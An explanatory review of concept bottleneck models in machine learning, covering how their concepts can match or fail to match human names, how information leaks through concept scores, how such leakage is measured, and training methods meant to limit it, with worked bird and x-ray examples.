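# Human-Aligned Concepts in Concept Bottleneck Models and How Vision-Language Models Supply Them

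## What a concept bottleneck model is and what it means for a concept to match its name

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first estimates which of a set of named concepts apply to an input, such as whether the bird in a photograph has a striped chest. It then predicts the answer, here the bird's species, from those estimates alone. An ordinary image classifier predicts the species directly from the pixels, and someone who wants to know why it chose that species finds only unnamed numbers inside it. A CBM provides a short list of concepts in plain words, and a person can change an entry and see whether the answer changes.

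Both uses depend on each concept matching its name. If the value labeled "striped chest" actually tracks the grass that striped birds tend to stand in, the model may still predict the right species, but its explanation will be false, and correcting the value won't have the effect the person intended. A learned concept is human-aligned if it responds to what people mean by its name and to nothing else. Learning such concepts, and checking whether a model has learned them, is harder than building the model.

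Researchers built face and animal recognisers on this two-step plan as early as 2009, but neural networks trained to go directly from pixels to answer soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the plan with modern networks and showed that it sacrifices little accuracy. The literature has grown quickly since then. Of the more than 100 papers surveyed in *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

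### The two parts and how they learn

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the true label and $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ for the $k$ concept labels that people have attached to the input. A CBM chains two functions. The concept predictor $g$ maps $x$ to $k$ concept scores, and the label predictor $f$ maps those scores to the final prediction:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

Since $f$ receives only the $k$ scores, any information the model uses about the image must pass through them. The concept predictor is normally a deep network, as opaque as any other. The label predictor is usually linear, so a person can see how much each concept contributed to the prediction. To turn an existing network into a CBM, Koh and colleagues resized one of its layers to $k$ units and added a loss that trains each unit to predict one concept. They did this for grading the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from 10 clinical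 concepts, such as bone spurs, and for identifying bird species from 112 visual attributes. People need to supply concept labels only for the training images.

The design assumes that the vocabulary (the list of concepts) captures all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. Knab and colleagues point out that if it doesn't, the missing information is either lost at the bottleneck or encoded in the scores of other concepts, and the latter is one form of leakage.

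Training uses a label loss $L_Y$, which penalises wrong labels, and a concept loss $L_{C_j}$ for each concept $j$. For yes/no concepts, the concept loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct value. If a concept is present, the loss is 0.11 when the model assigns it probability 0.9 and 2.30 when the model assigns it 0.1. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the losses.

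- **Independent training** fits the concept predictor to the human concept labels and, separately, fits the label predictor to those same human labels: $f$ minimises $\sum_i L_Y(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)})$, where $i$ runs over the training examples. Only at test time does $f$ have to work from predicted scores.
- **Sequential training** fits the concept predictor first and then fits the label predictor to its outputs, so that $f$ can adapt to the mistakes $g$ tends to make.
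- **Joint training** fits both at once by minimising $\sum_i \big[L_Y(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)})\big]$, where the number $\lambda > 0$ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the label.

In joint training, $\lambda$ controls how closely the concepts must match their names. As it approaches zero, the concept labels stop constraining the model, and the CBM becomes an ordinary network with a narrow middle layer. At very large values, joint training behaves like sequential training. On the bird task, Koh and colleagues settled on $\lambda = 0.01$, and the joint model named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 24.3% for sequential training, 24.0% for independent training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy because it can adjust the concepts to help predict the species. On the x-ray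 task, all three kinds of CBM had slightly lower error than the ordinary network.

### A worked example with three concepts

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a CBM that tells apart two North American birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. Three of its concepts are "striped chest", "crested head" and "white throat". In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a positive total means Savannah and a negative total means Le Conte's. The photograph shows a Savannah sparrow, but the concept predictor misses the stripes.

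| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped chest | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| crested head | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| white throat | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| constant | | | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| **Total** | | | **−1.1** | **1.6** |

Each contribution is the score times the weight. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, converts the total $t$ of −1.1 to a probability of about 25% for Savannah, so the model wrongly answers "Le Conte's". The contributions show why. The white throat counts toward Savannah, but the stripes, which have the largest weight, add almost nothing because their score is only 0.1. If a person who can see the stripes changes that score to 1, the total rises to 1.6 and the probability to 83%, so the model answers "Savannah". Replacing a predicted concept value and recomputing the label is called an intervention.

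This step can be more complicated in a real model. The label predictor in Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models takes logits, which are unbounded scores from before the conversion to probabilities, so no value obviously means "present". They set present concepts to the 95th percentile of the logits seen in training and absent ones to the 5th. They also replaced related concepts together, reasoning that a person who looks at a wing can tell its colour, not merely whether it is red. With x-rays, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from a radiologist. Another reason the bird results are optimistic is that the corrections assume every bird of a species has the same attributes.

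One of their control experiments bears more directly on whether concepts match their names. They trained a joint x-ray model with $\lambda = 0.01$, low enough for the label loss to dominate training. Replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error. True concept values help only if the label predictor has learned to treat each score as the concept it is named for, and this model's label predictor had not.

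This kind of intervention changes only a number in the model, not the patient or the bird. For example, swelling may help predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting a mistaken "swelling" score can then improve the prediction, even though treating the swelling would not change the arthritis.

### Vision-language models and the recurring datasets

Concept labels are expensive. Many recent CBMs therefore take them from a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images together with text, and a CBM built this way is a VLM-guided CBM. The VLM that appears most often is CLIP. It has an image encoder $E_X$ and a text encoder $E_T$, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, a vector, of the same length. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe how this serves a CBM: because images and texts share one space of vectors, the similarity between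 an image and a concept's name can stand in for the strength of that concept in the image. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(x, t) = \frac{E_X(x) \cdot E_T(t)}{\lVert E_X(x)\rVert \, \lVert E_T(t)\rVert}$$

where $t$ is the text, such as "a striped chest". It depends on the angle between the vectors and ignores their lengths: 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. If the image encoder returned (3, 4) and the text encoder (4, 3), the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96, while a text at (4, −3) would score 0. Real encoders use hundreds of dimensions. Other VLMs draw a box around the thing a phrase describes, or answer a question about the picture.

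Five image datasets recur in experiments on these models.

- **CUB** holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes/no attributes that most CBM studies cut to the 112 that Koh and colleagues kept.
- **CelebA** holds about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes/no attributes, such as hair colour, glasses and smiling.
- **Shapes3d** consists of computer-drawn scenes in which a single object varies in shape, colour and orientation against a varying background.
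- **ImageNet-100** is a subset of 100 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals.
- **Places365** contains photographs of scenes, such as kitchens and forest paths, in 365 categories.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) had their models predict the CelebA attribute "gender" from the other 39 attributes. For Shapes3d, they defined 42 yes/no concepts and had the models decide whether the picture contained a red pill shape.

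### Three conditions for a human-aligned concept

"The concept matches its name" runs together three requirements that can come apart.

The most familiar sense of matching is agreement, meaning that the model and people pick out the same inputs as having the concept. Concept accuracy measures this, but it is only as reliable as the labels. In CUB, a single crowdworker without birding expertise supplied each annotation, and some called a belly red where others called it rufous. Koh and colleagues reduced this inconsistency by taking a majority vote within each species, so if more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. A model that correctly identifies an unusual bird's features can then be marked wrong.

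The score of a human-aligned concept must also contain no information about the label, or about other concepts, beyond what the concept's name covers. Koh and colleagues treated concept accuracy as an estimate of how well the model's concepts align with the true ones. It would be a good estimate if the outputs were only yes or no and were checked on every possible input. But the label predictor usually receives a graded score, which can contain more information than a yes or no.

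Suppose the concept predictor for "striped chest" gives 0.9 to every Savannah sparrow, 0.6 to every song sparrow, which also has a striped chest, and less than 0.5 to every bird without stripes. With a cut-off at 0.5, every yes-or-no prediction is correct. But a linear label predictor with a weight of 20 and a constant of −15 turns 0.9 into +3 and 0.6 into −3, so it can separate the two species by this concept alone. A concept can therefore leak even when it is perfectly accurate, and the explanation here would read "Savannah sparrow, because of the striped chest", although both species have one.

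Trained models show the same gap. Debole and colleagues trained a standard CBM on the correct concept labels of Shapes3d. Its concept accuracy, measured by AUC, was 0.99, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than one without it. Their leakage measure was still 0.18, on a scale from 0, where the learned concepts carry no more information about the label than the true concept values do, to 1.

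The remaining condition is that people can recognise the concept, meaning they can find out what the score responds to and see that it is what they had in mind. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* that standard CBMs don't meet this condition at all. The score for "has stripes" may depend on a texture or a background, such as grass, that tends to appear with stripes, and the user sees only the name and the score. Heat maps that mark the important pixels don't show what the concept responds to in general, because they explain one prediction at a time. The abstract's phrase "no way to verify" is a little strong, since testing on new labelled images gives some evidence. But that test can't distinguish stripes from grass if the two also appear together in the test images.

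### Alignment as the transfer of names

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) turns these intuitions into a definition. In its account, generative factors $G_1, \dots, G_n$, such as an object's colour and shape, cause the image. The machine maps the image to scores $M_1, \dots, M_k$, and a person maps it to concepts $H_1, \dots, H_\ell$. The names belong to the person's concepts, and the question is whether a name keeps its meaning when we transfer it from one of these concepts to one of the machine's scores.

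A person's concepts need not match the causes of the image. Most people can see that an apple is red without knowing the biology that makes it red. People also have different vocabularies, so a term that a doctor needs, such as "intraepithelial," may mean nothing to a patient.

We can test a name by supposing that the person has a set of knobs, each of which controls one factor in the world, and can see the machine's scores. "Colour" is a fair name for a score if turning the colour knob changes that score in a way the person can follow, and turning the other knobs leaves it unchanged. Turning a knob changes the object itself, whereas the interventions described earlier overwrite a number inside the model.

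The formal version begins with factors that can vary separately, and for simplicity takes the nameable factors themselves as the person's concepts. The machine's scores are aligned if each one has the form

$$M_j = \mu_j(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j)$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out the single factor that belongs to score $j$, and $N_j$ is independent random noise. Two requirements apply:

- **No mixing.** As long as $G_{\pi(j)}$ stays fixed, $M_j$ does not change, even when someone forcibly changes all the other factors.
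- **Monotonicity.** As $G_{\pi(j)}$ increases, the average value of $M_j$ always rises or always falls.

The ban on mixing is equivalent to disentanglement, which means that one concept's score contains no information about another concept. Concepts can still be correlated in the data. For example, most striped birds may stand in grass, as long as moving one onto snow doesn't change its "striped" score. Disentanglement alone is too weak, because a score could depend only on size but be 0.2 for small objects, 0.9 for medium ones and 0.4 for large ones. People would find it hard to call this score "size". Monotonicity excludes it because it rises and then falls as size increases.

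Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned concepts cannot leak. They illustrate leakage with white shapes on a black background. A concept predictor learns shape and size from complete labels, but in practice someone can often use its two scores to guess, better than chance, which corner the shape is near. The scores then contain information about position, so they break the no-mixing rule however accurate they are about shape and size. In the journal version of the paper, the researchers also describe how this can make explanations misleading. If the concept "red" also fires on a few blue objects, and this leads the model to class a blue object as positive, the user wrongly concludes that the object is positive because it is red.

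A concept score can satisfy this definition and still be inaccurate. It could always fall when stripes appear, which would make it wrong about every bird, or it could be so noisy that it averages 0.51 with stripes and 0.49 without. The reversed score is harmless once someone notices and flips it, but the noisy score is nearly useless for detecting stripes. Concept accuracy and alignment therefore have to be checked separately.

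Two extensions make the definition of alignment fit real vocabularies better. Some ideas take several numbers to express, such as a position in the plane, so Marconato and colleagues also define alignment for blocks of scores. Scores within a block can mix factors if a person can anticipate how the block will respond. A block that combined nose shape with sky colour would fail this test. They acknowledge that which blocks people can anticipate depends on their knowledge and mental limits, which only user studies can measure. The second extension covers factors that may cause one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so a change in temperature should change both the "temperature" score and the "colour" score, and block-wise alignment is enough to ensure this.

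This definition is easier to test on Shapes3d, where a program draws the scene and can change one factor at a time, than on photographs of birds, where nobody can remove the stripes and leave the rest unchanged. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022), an earlier paper with a simpler form of the definition, draws on a known result that learning from unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee disentanglement. Alignment is stricter, so unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee it either. Labelling even a small share of the examples can be enough to achieve disentanglement, so it matters where the labels come from and whose understanding of the concept's name they record.

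## How concepts trained on human labels come to carry other information

Careful labels don't guarantee an aligned concept. They train the concept predictor to make each score high or low but only loosely constrain its exact value, which the label predictor uses. Most of the extra information in a supervised CBM is carried in these exact values.

### Why joint training rewards leakage

The chests of the Savannah sparrow and the song sparrow both count as "striped" but can receive different scores. Suppose the two species are equally common, no other concept in the vocabulary tells them apart, and "striped chest" scores 0.93 for the Savannah sparrow and 0.71 for the song sparrow. A label predictor with a weight of 40 and a constant of −32.8 turns these scores into +4.4 and −4.4, and so assigns each bird to the correct species with a probability of 98.8%.

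Joint training pushes the model toward this arrangement. If both birds scored 0.93, the label predictor could do no better than chance, and the label loss would be 0.69 per photograph. The gap reduces that loss to 0.01. It also raises the concept loss on the song sparrow from 0.07 to 0.34, an average increase of 0.13 over the two photographs. Training multiplies the concept loss by $\lambda$, which Koh and colleagues set to 0.01 for birds. The gap therefore lowers the label loss by 0.68 and raises the weighted concept loss by 0.0013.

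This trade lowers the total loss until $\lambda$ reaches about 5, and beyond that a smaller gap between the scores still lowers it. Scores of 0.93 and 0.92 work just as well if the weight is 880, and they lower the total loss until $\lambda$ exceeds 120. Weights that large also amplify noise in the scores, so a high $\lambda$ reduces leakage in practice, though it doesn't remove the incentive for it.

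The relation between two concept scores can also carry extra information. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) give the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. The concept predictor can learn to score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs. Both concepts are still predicted correctly for every animal, but the label predictor can separate cats from dogs by comparing the two scores.

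They identify two shortcomings of the bottleneck that make leakage useful for predicting the label. The more obvious one is an incomplete set of concepts, since the model can then lower its loss by passing the missing information through any available route. The other is that a standard concept predictor estimates each concept separately and cannot represent that two of them are mutually exclusive. Suppose it can't tell whether an animal has fur or scales and gives each a probability of 0.5. Sampling each one independently as yes or no gives the animal both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter. A label predictor that receives the two raw scores can learn that the pair (0.5, 0.5) means "one or the other".

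Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave early evidence that joint training has this effect in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained joint models on the knee x-rays with a single concept in the bottleneck, repeating this for each of the 10 clinical concepts. They compared these models with an "oracle", a label predictor that receives the true value of the same concept. A single concept gives limited information about arthritis, and the oracle's typical error on the severity scale ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The joint models' error ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. With all 10 concepts the joint model reached 0.42, so a single score was nearly as useful as 10, which is possible only if it carried much more information than its own concept. The joint models used $\lambda = 1$, a hundred times the value used for birds.

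Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent and sequential training avoid the problem, since their concept predictors are trained without the label, and that these models perform about as well as the oracle. Their results roughly support this, but the sequential models did slightly better than the oracle on nine of the 10 concepts, by as much as 0.09. A score containing information only about its concept shouldn't do better than the concept's true value.

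### Leakage without any training on the label

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested sequential training with concepts that were useless for the task. They removed every 4 and 5 from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the two concepts, so the true value of both was "no" for every image. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones. A network given the true concept values could do no better than chance, about 50%, but a network trained on the scores of a finished and frozen concept predictor reached 69% accuracy.

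The scores were informative because a classifier's confidence depends on where an image lies relative to the boundary between "yes" and "no", so two images on the same side can get different scores if they lie at different distances from it. Both scores correlated with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most (−0.72 for "is a 4" and −0.67 for "is a 5"). That position alone is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

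The digit test is deliberately extreme. A concept predictor trained without any 4s has no examples from which to learn what a 4 looks like, and few real vocabularies contain concepts that are absent from every training image. In a companion experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used concepts that do vary across the training images. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values and counted every image on one side of a plane as an example of a "concept". The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, now with only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

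| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from true yes/no values | Accuracy from predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network working from the pixels reached 99%, so 100 meaningless scores let most of the useful information through. The middle column matters too. Even true yes/no answers to meaningless questions predict the digit's parity fairly well if there are enough of them, and therefore high task accuracy is weak evidence that a vocabulary means anything. Scores leaked more than yes/no values at every size. (Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, report this finding the wrong way round.)

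How much extra information concept scores carry also depends on engineering choices, such as whether the scores are bounded. Mahinpei and colleagues used an artificial dataset with two input features and three concepts, in which the true concept values predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. With the same data and concepts, predicted scores gave 95.9% accuracy when they were unbounded and 89.5% when they were limited to between 0 and 1.

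### How one concept gets into another's score

A third experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows both entanglement and the effect of a missing concept. They generated three independent numbers and defined one concept for each, which was true if the number was positive. The label was "yes" if at least two of the numbers were positive. Someone who knows only two of the concepts is certain of the label when those two agree and has to guess when they differ, which gives 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875.

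A jointly trained CBM with only those two concepts in its bottleneck achieved an AUC of 0.999, although it had no unit or labels for the third concept. Information about the third concept had gone into the other two scores, each of which predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75 (0.5 means no information). The two scores still looked good by the usual measure, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98 for the concepts they were named after.

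Adding the third concept to the vocabulary reduced the entanglement but didn't end it. Each score now predicted its own concept almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999, but it also predicted each of the other two with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.67, although the three concepts were independent in the data. In the explanation, one concept also appeared more important for the label than it was. Leaving a spare, unnamed unit for the missing concept was no better, because the unit captured that concept in only some training runs. Making the scores uncorrelated isn't enough either, because uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other.

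All of these experiments used small networks on toy data, and the label predictors were neural networks, which can extract patterns that a single linear layer would miss. The experiments show that leakage can happen under conditions where people had assumed it couldn't, but they are a poor guide to how much leakage a large model has.

### Whether the score depends on the right part of the image

Besides carrying information beyond its concept, a score can reach the right answer from the wrong evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this second problem with attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, tracks how the score changes as random noise is gradually turned into the image, and assigns each pixel its share of the change. They applied it to bird photographs for which the model had predicted the concept correctly.

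For "wing pattern", the maps covered the entire bird. For "leg colour", none of the three mapping methods highlighted the leg. The independently trained model did no better than the joint one, so the label loss can't be the whole explanation. The labels probably contributed. Since all birds of a species share the same attribute labels, a network that recognises the species from its overall appearance can also predict the labelled leg colour, and training doesn't penalise it for ignoring the leg.

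The maps are at most suggestive, because Margeloiu and colleagues showed only a handful of images, did not count how often the problem occurred, and suspected that existing mapping methods are poorly suited to concept models.

Later work changed the image instead of interpreting a map. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) assumes that features outside a concept's own region have no bearing on whether the concept is present. A predictor that uses them may be relying on a coincidence, even when the dataset contains no shortcut that would reward it. The paper's tests alter irrelevant features and check whether the concept prediction changes, and many models in practical use failed them. Sinha and Zhang also describe the reverse test, in which researchers cover the part of the image that contains the concept. The models still gave values for completely hidden concepts.

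This evidence is stronger than the maps, but it concerns a different fault. A "leg colour" score that doesn't depend on the leg may carry no more information about the species than leg colour itself does, but it would still be wrong for a bird with unusually coloured legs.

### Measuring leakage in bits

By 2025 researchers had begun to measure leakage with information theory. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, which is 1 bit for two equally common species. The mutual information $I(a; b)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses these quantities to separate two kinds of leakage. A score $\hat{c}_i$ has task leakage if it contains more information about the label than the true concept $c_i$ does, and interconcept leakage if it contains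 more information about another concept than $c_i$ does. Interconcept leakage is the information that entanglement adds beyond any real connection between the concepts.

Two scores from 2025 put numbers on this, concepts-task leakage (CTL) and interconcept leakage (ICL). *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives definitions equivalent to

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{I(y; \hat{c}_i) - I(y; c_i),\; 0\}}{H(y)}$$

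$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \frac{\max\{I(\hat{c}_j; \hat{c}_i) - I(c_j; c_i),\; 0\}}{\sqrt{H(\hat{c}_j)\,H(\hat{c}_i)}}$$

Each formula subtracts the information that the true concepts already carry, because a good concept should be informative about the label and real concepts are often related to each other. In the sparrow example, the true value of "striped chest" is the same for both species, so it carries 0 bits about the species. The scores 0.93 and 0.71 identify the species exactly and carry 1 bit, so CTL is $(1 - 0)/1 = 1$, the maximum.

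CTL examines one score at a time, so it can miss information carried by a combination of scores. Suppose the "fur" and "tail" scores both vary widely from photograph to photograph, and cats differ from dogs only in which of the two scores is slightly higher. Either score alone then gives almost no information about the species. ICL would detect this leakage because the two scores rise and fall together far more than the true concepts do.

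Both can also be zero when the concept is wrong. If a "striped chest" score actually tracks grass, it loses the information that stripes carry about the label and gains the information that grass carries. If the two amounts are equal, they cancel in the CTL subtraction.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-based Methods*, avoid both problems with CTL by taking all the concepts together and asking what the scores add for someone who already knows the true values:

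$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Researchers can't compute these entropies directly for real data, so they train two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true concepts plus the model's scores. The difference between their average losses is the estimate of leakage. For the sparrows, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the label given the true concepts and none once the scores are added, so the leakage is 1 bit.

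Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimate on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information the "predicted" concepts contained. They varied the number of examples from 500 to 10,000, the number of concepts from 50 to 200, and the amount of noise. The estimate fell as the true leakage fell in nearly every configuration, but its quality depended heavily on the classifier. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests, which also combine trees, often gave negative values, although an amount of information cannot be negative.

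They estimated generally higher leakage with 50 concepts than with 200, and suggest that a narrow bottleneck increases the potential for leakage, though it may also make the entropies harder to estimate. In a preliminary test on actual jointly trained CBMs, leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, as the loss calculation above predicts. All the data were synthetic, so it is still unclear how well the estimate works on photographs.

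All three measures treat the human label as the full meaning of the concept. If annotators can only answer "yes" or "no", a score that accurately records how bold the stripes are counts as leaking whenever boldness helps predict the species. Whether that is a fault depends on what people mean by "striped".

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed CTL and ICL for four kinds of concept model, each trained once, using concepts found by a discovery method. CEM, a concept embedding model, represents each concept by a vector, which can hold more information than a single number. ProbCBM represents each concept by a probability distribution, and ECBM scores how well an input, a set of concepts and a label fit together.

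| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The richer representations leak about twice as much task information as the standard CBM. ECBM's near-perfect leakage score is misleading because the model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so no task information needs to pass through them. A low leakage score is a good sign only if the model's label prediction depends on its concepts.

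### Why accuracy hides leakage and corrections expose it

Leakage improves task accuracy, the measure that most developers check. Of the three kinds of CBM that Koh and colleagues trained to identify bird species, the joint model made the fewest species errors and also had the lowest concept error, 3.1% compared with 3.4% for the other two. A developer comparing them on both measures would choose the joint model.

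Comparing training methods may not reveal whether concept scores carry other information. When Margeloiu and colleagues used all 10 x-ray concepts, the joint and sequential models had the same error, 0.42. A large difference in what information their scores could carry appeared only when the vocabulary was cut to one concept. A more informative test compares the model with a label predictor trained and tested on true concept values. If predicted concepts give more accurate labels than true ones, the scores contain information beyond the concepts.

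Interventions expose the problem because they overwrite the exact score. Suppose a person looks at the song sparrow, sees the stripes and raises the score from 0.71 to 1. The total goes from −4.4 to +7.2, and the model switches from the right species to the wrong one with near certainty, even though the bird does have stripes and the model had already predicted them. Havasi and colleagues make the general point that setting a concept such as "fur" to 1 deletes whatever the original score encoded, which can lower accuracy.

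*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often correcting concept predictions makes the label prediction worse. The study used hybrid CBMs, which add unnamed units beside the concept scores to carry information missing from the concept vocabulary, and trained them on CUB with 80 different vocabularies of 50 concepts. In ordinarily trained models, replacing all 50 concept predictions with the true values raised the average label loss by 0.0198. The harm was greater for vocabularies that lacked more label information.

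In practice, people correct a few concepts and stop, so Verghese and colleagues tracked the loss as they corrected concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They included models trained to perform well once every concept is correct, in which correcting all the concepts no longer did harm. Even in these models, 91.2% of the orders raised the loss above its uncorrected level at some point. Harmful corrections were therefore common, but the increases in loss were small, averaging 0.0054 at the worst point.

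Besides leakage, these errors can come from correcting one concept while leaving related ones unchanged, even when the vocabulary is complete. The correction can produce a combination absent from the label predictor's training data, such as a bird with a red wing and no red anywhere else in its description.

Leakage doesn't always ruin interventions either. Espinosa Zarlenga compared several leaky models on a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. Some gained almost nothing from corrections, while others gained at least as much as an independently trained CBM with very little leakage. Most of the models that responded well had been trained with true values randomly replacing some of their predicted concepts.

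## Training methods that limit leakage, and the case for allowing some

The exact values of concept scores carry most of the leaked information, so the simplest remedy is to hide those values from the label predictor. Other methods change how the model produces the scores. With either approach, the model tends to make more labeling errors if its vocabulary lacks a concept the task needs. Researchers disagree about whether these added errors are a fault or a sign that the method works.

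### Passing on only yes or no

In what Havasi and colleagues call a hard CBM, the label predictor learns from the true yes/no values and never sees a graded score. To classify a new image, the model draws many sets of yes/no answers from its concept probabilities (200 in their experiments), predicts the label from each set and averages the results:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid c^{(m)}), \qquad c^{(m)} \sim p(c \mid x)$$

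If "striped chest" has probability 0.93 for one bird and 0.71 for another, the averages still differ, because "no" comes up more often for the second bird. But the label predictor has learned only what "yes" and "no" imply, so it can't use 0.71 as a code for "song sparrow".

A model that draws each concept's answer separately can give an animal both fur and scales, as in the earlier example. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts in sequence, each from the image and the answers already drawn. Once the model draws "yes" for "fur", the probability of "scales" drops. When a person corrects one concept, the predictions for related concepts also change, including those earlier in the sequence, because the model gives more weight to sets of answers that fit the correction.

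On the CUB birds, they counted a photograph's concepts as correct only if all 112 were right:

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The hard models also became more accurate as people corrected concepts, while the joint models got worse. The 81.4% needs some care because birds of a species share their concept labels, so a predictor that recognises the species can fill in all 112. The two figures in the last row are almost equal. On hospital records with 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", predicting concepts in sequence raised the share of fully correct cases only from 38.7% to 41.0%. Training took about five times as long as for an ordinary CBM on the birds and seven times as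 long on the hospital records. The hard models also used a small neural network as the label predictor, so users can't read off each concept's contribution as they could with a linear model.

Yes/no answers can't supply information that the vocabulary lacks. For this, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unnamed units (100 for the birds) that the model learns without concept labels and passes to the label predictor beside the concepts. To estimate how much the vocabulary leaves out, they define a completeness score:

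$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

If the image and concepts together settle 2 bits of uncertainty about the label and the concepts alone settle 1, then $C$ is 0.5.

The side channel can also be turned off by using a small second network to estimate the unnamed values from the concepts, so that the prediction depends on the concepts alone. In tests with reduced vocabularies, the model roughly matched the accuracy of a leaky joint model when the side channel was on and that of a concept-only model when it was off. Havasi and colleagues found that interventions worked nearly as well as in a model with the full vocabulary, except when the bird model had only one or two groups of concepts. Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel would make interventions useless.

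### Aligning concepts and rejecting unfamiliar images

GlanceNets, which Marconato and colleagues built to satisfy their definition of alignment, have to redraw the image as well as classify it. An encoder turns the image into concept scores $z_J$ and some unnamed factors, and a decoder reconstructs the image from both. Only the concept scores reach the label predictor, so the unnamed factors can absorb details such as the background without affecting the label. For each image, training maximises

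$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z) + \log p(y \mid z_J)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid y)\big) - \gamma\, \Omega(z, g)$$

The first two terms reward an accurate reconstruction and a correct label. The third, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's output distribution is from a bell-shaped distribution around a centre for each class. Keeping the two close encourages separate scores to track separate factors. The last term penalises disagreement with the human concept labels $g$, which may cover only part of the data.

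Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with ordinary CBMs on three image collections, with concept labels for 1% to 100% of the training images. GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as accurate. With full labels on CelebA, their alignment score was almost 8% higher.

In the GlanceNets paper, better alignment did not reduce leakage by itself. The paper treats leakage as a problem of unfamiliar inputs, in which something that stayed constant in training varies later. A GlanceNet therefore refuses to classify an image if its concept scores lie far from every class centre or if the decoder reconstructs it poorly. In a version of Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment, the models were trained only on 4s and 5s. An ordinary CBM's two concept scores predicted whether the other digits were odd or even with about 64% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The GlanceNet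 rejected about 85% of the digits and reached 51% accuracy, but without the rejection step it reached about 65%.

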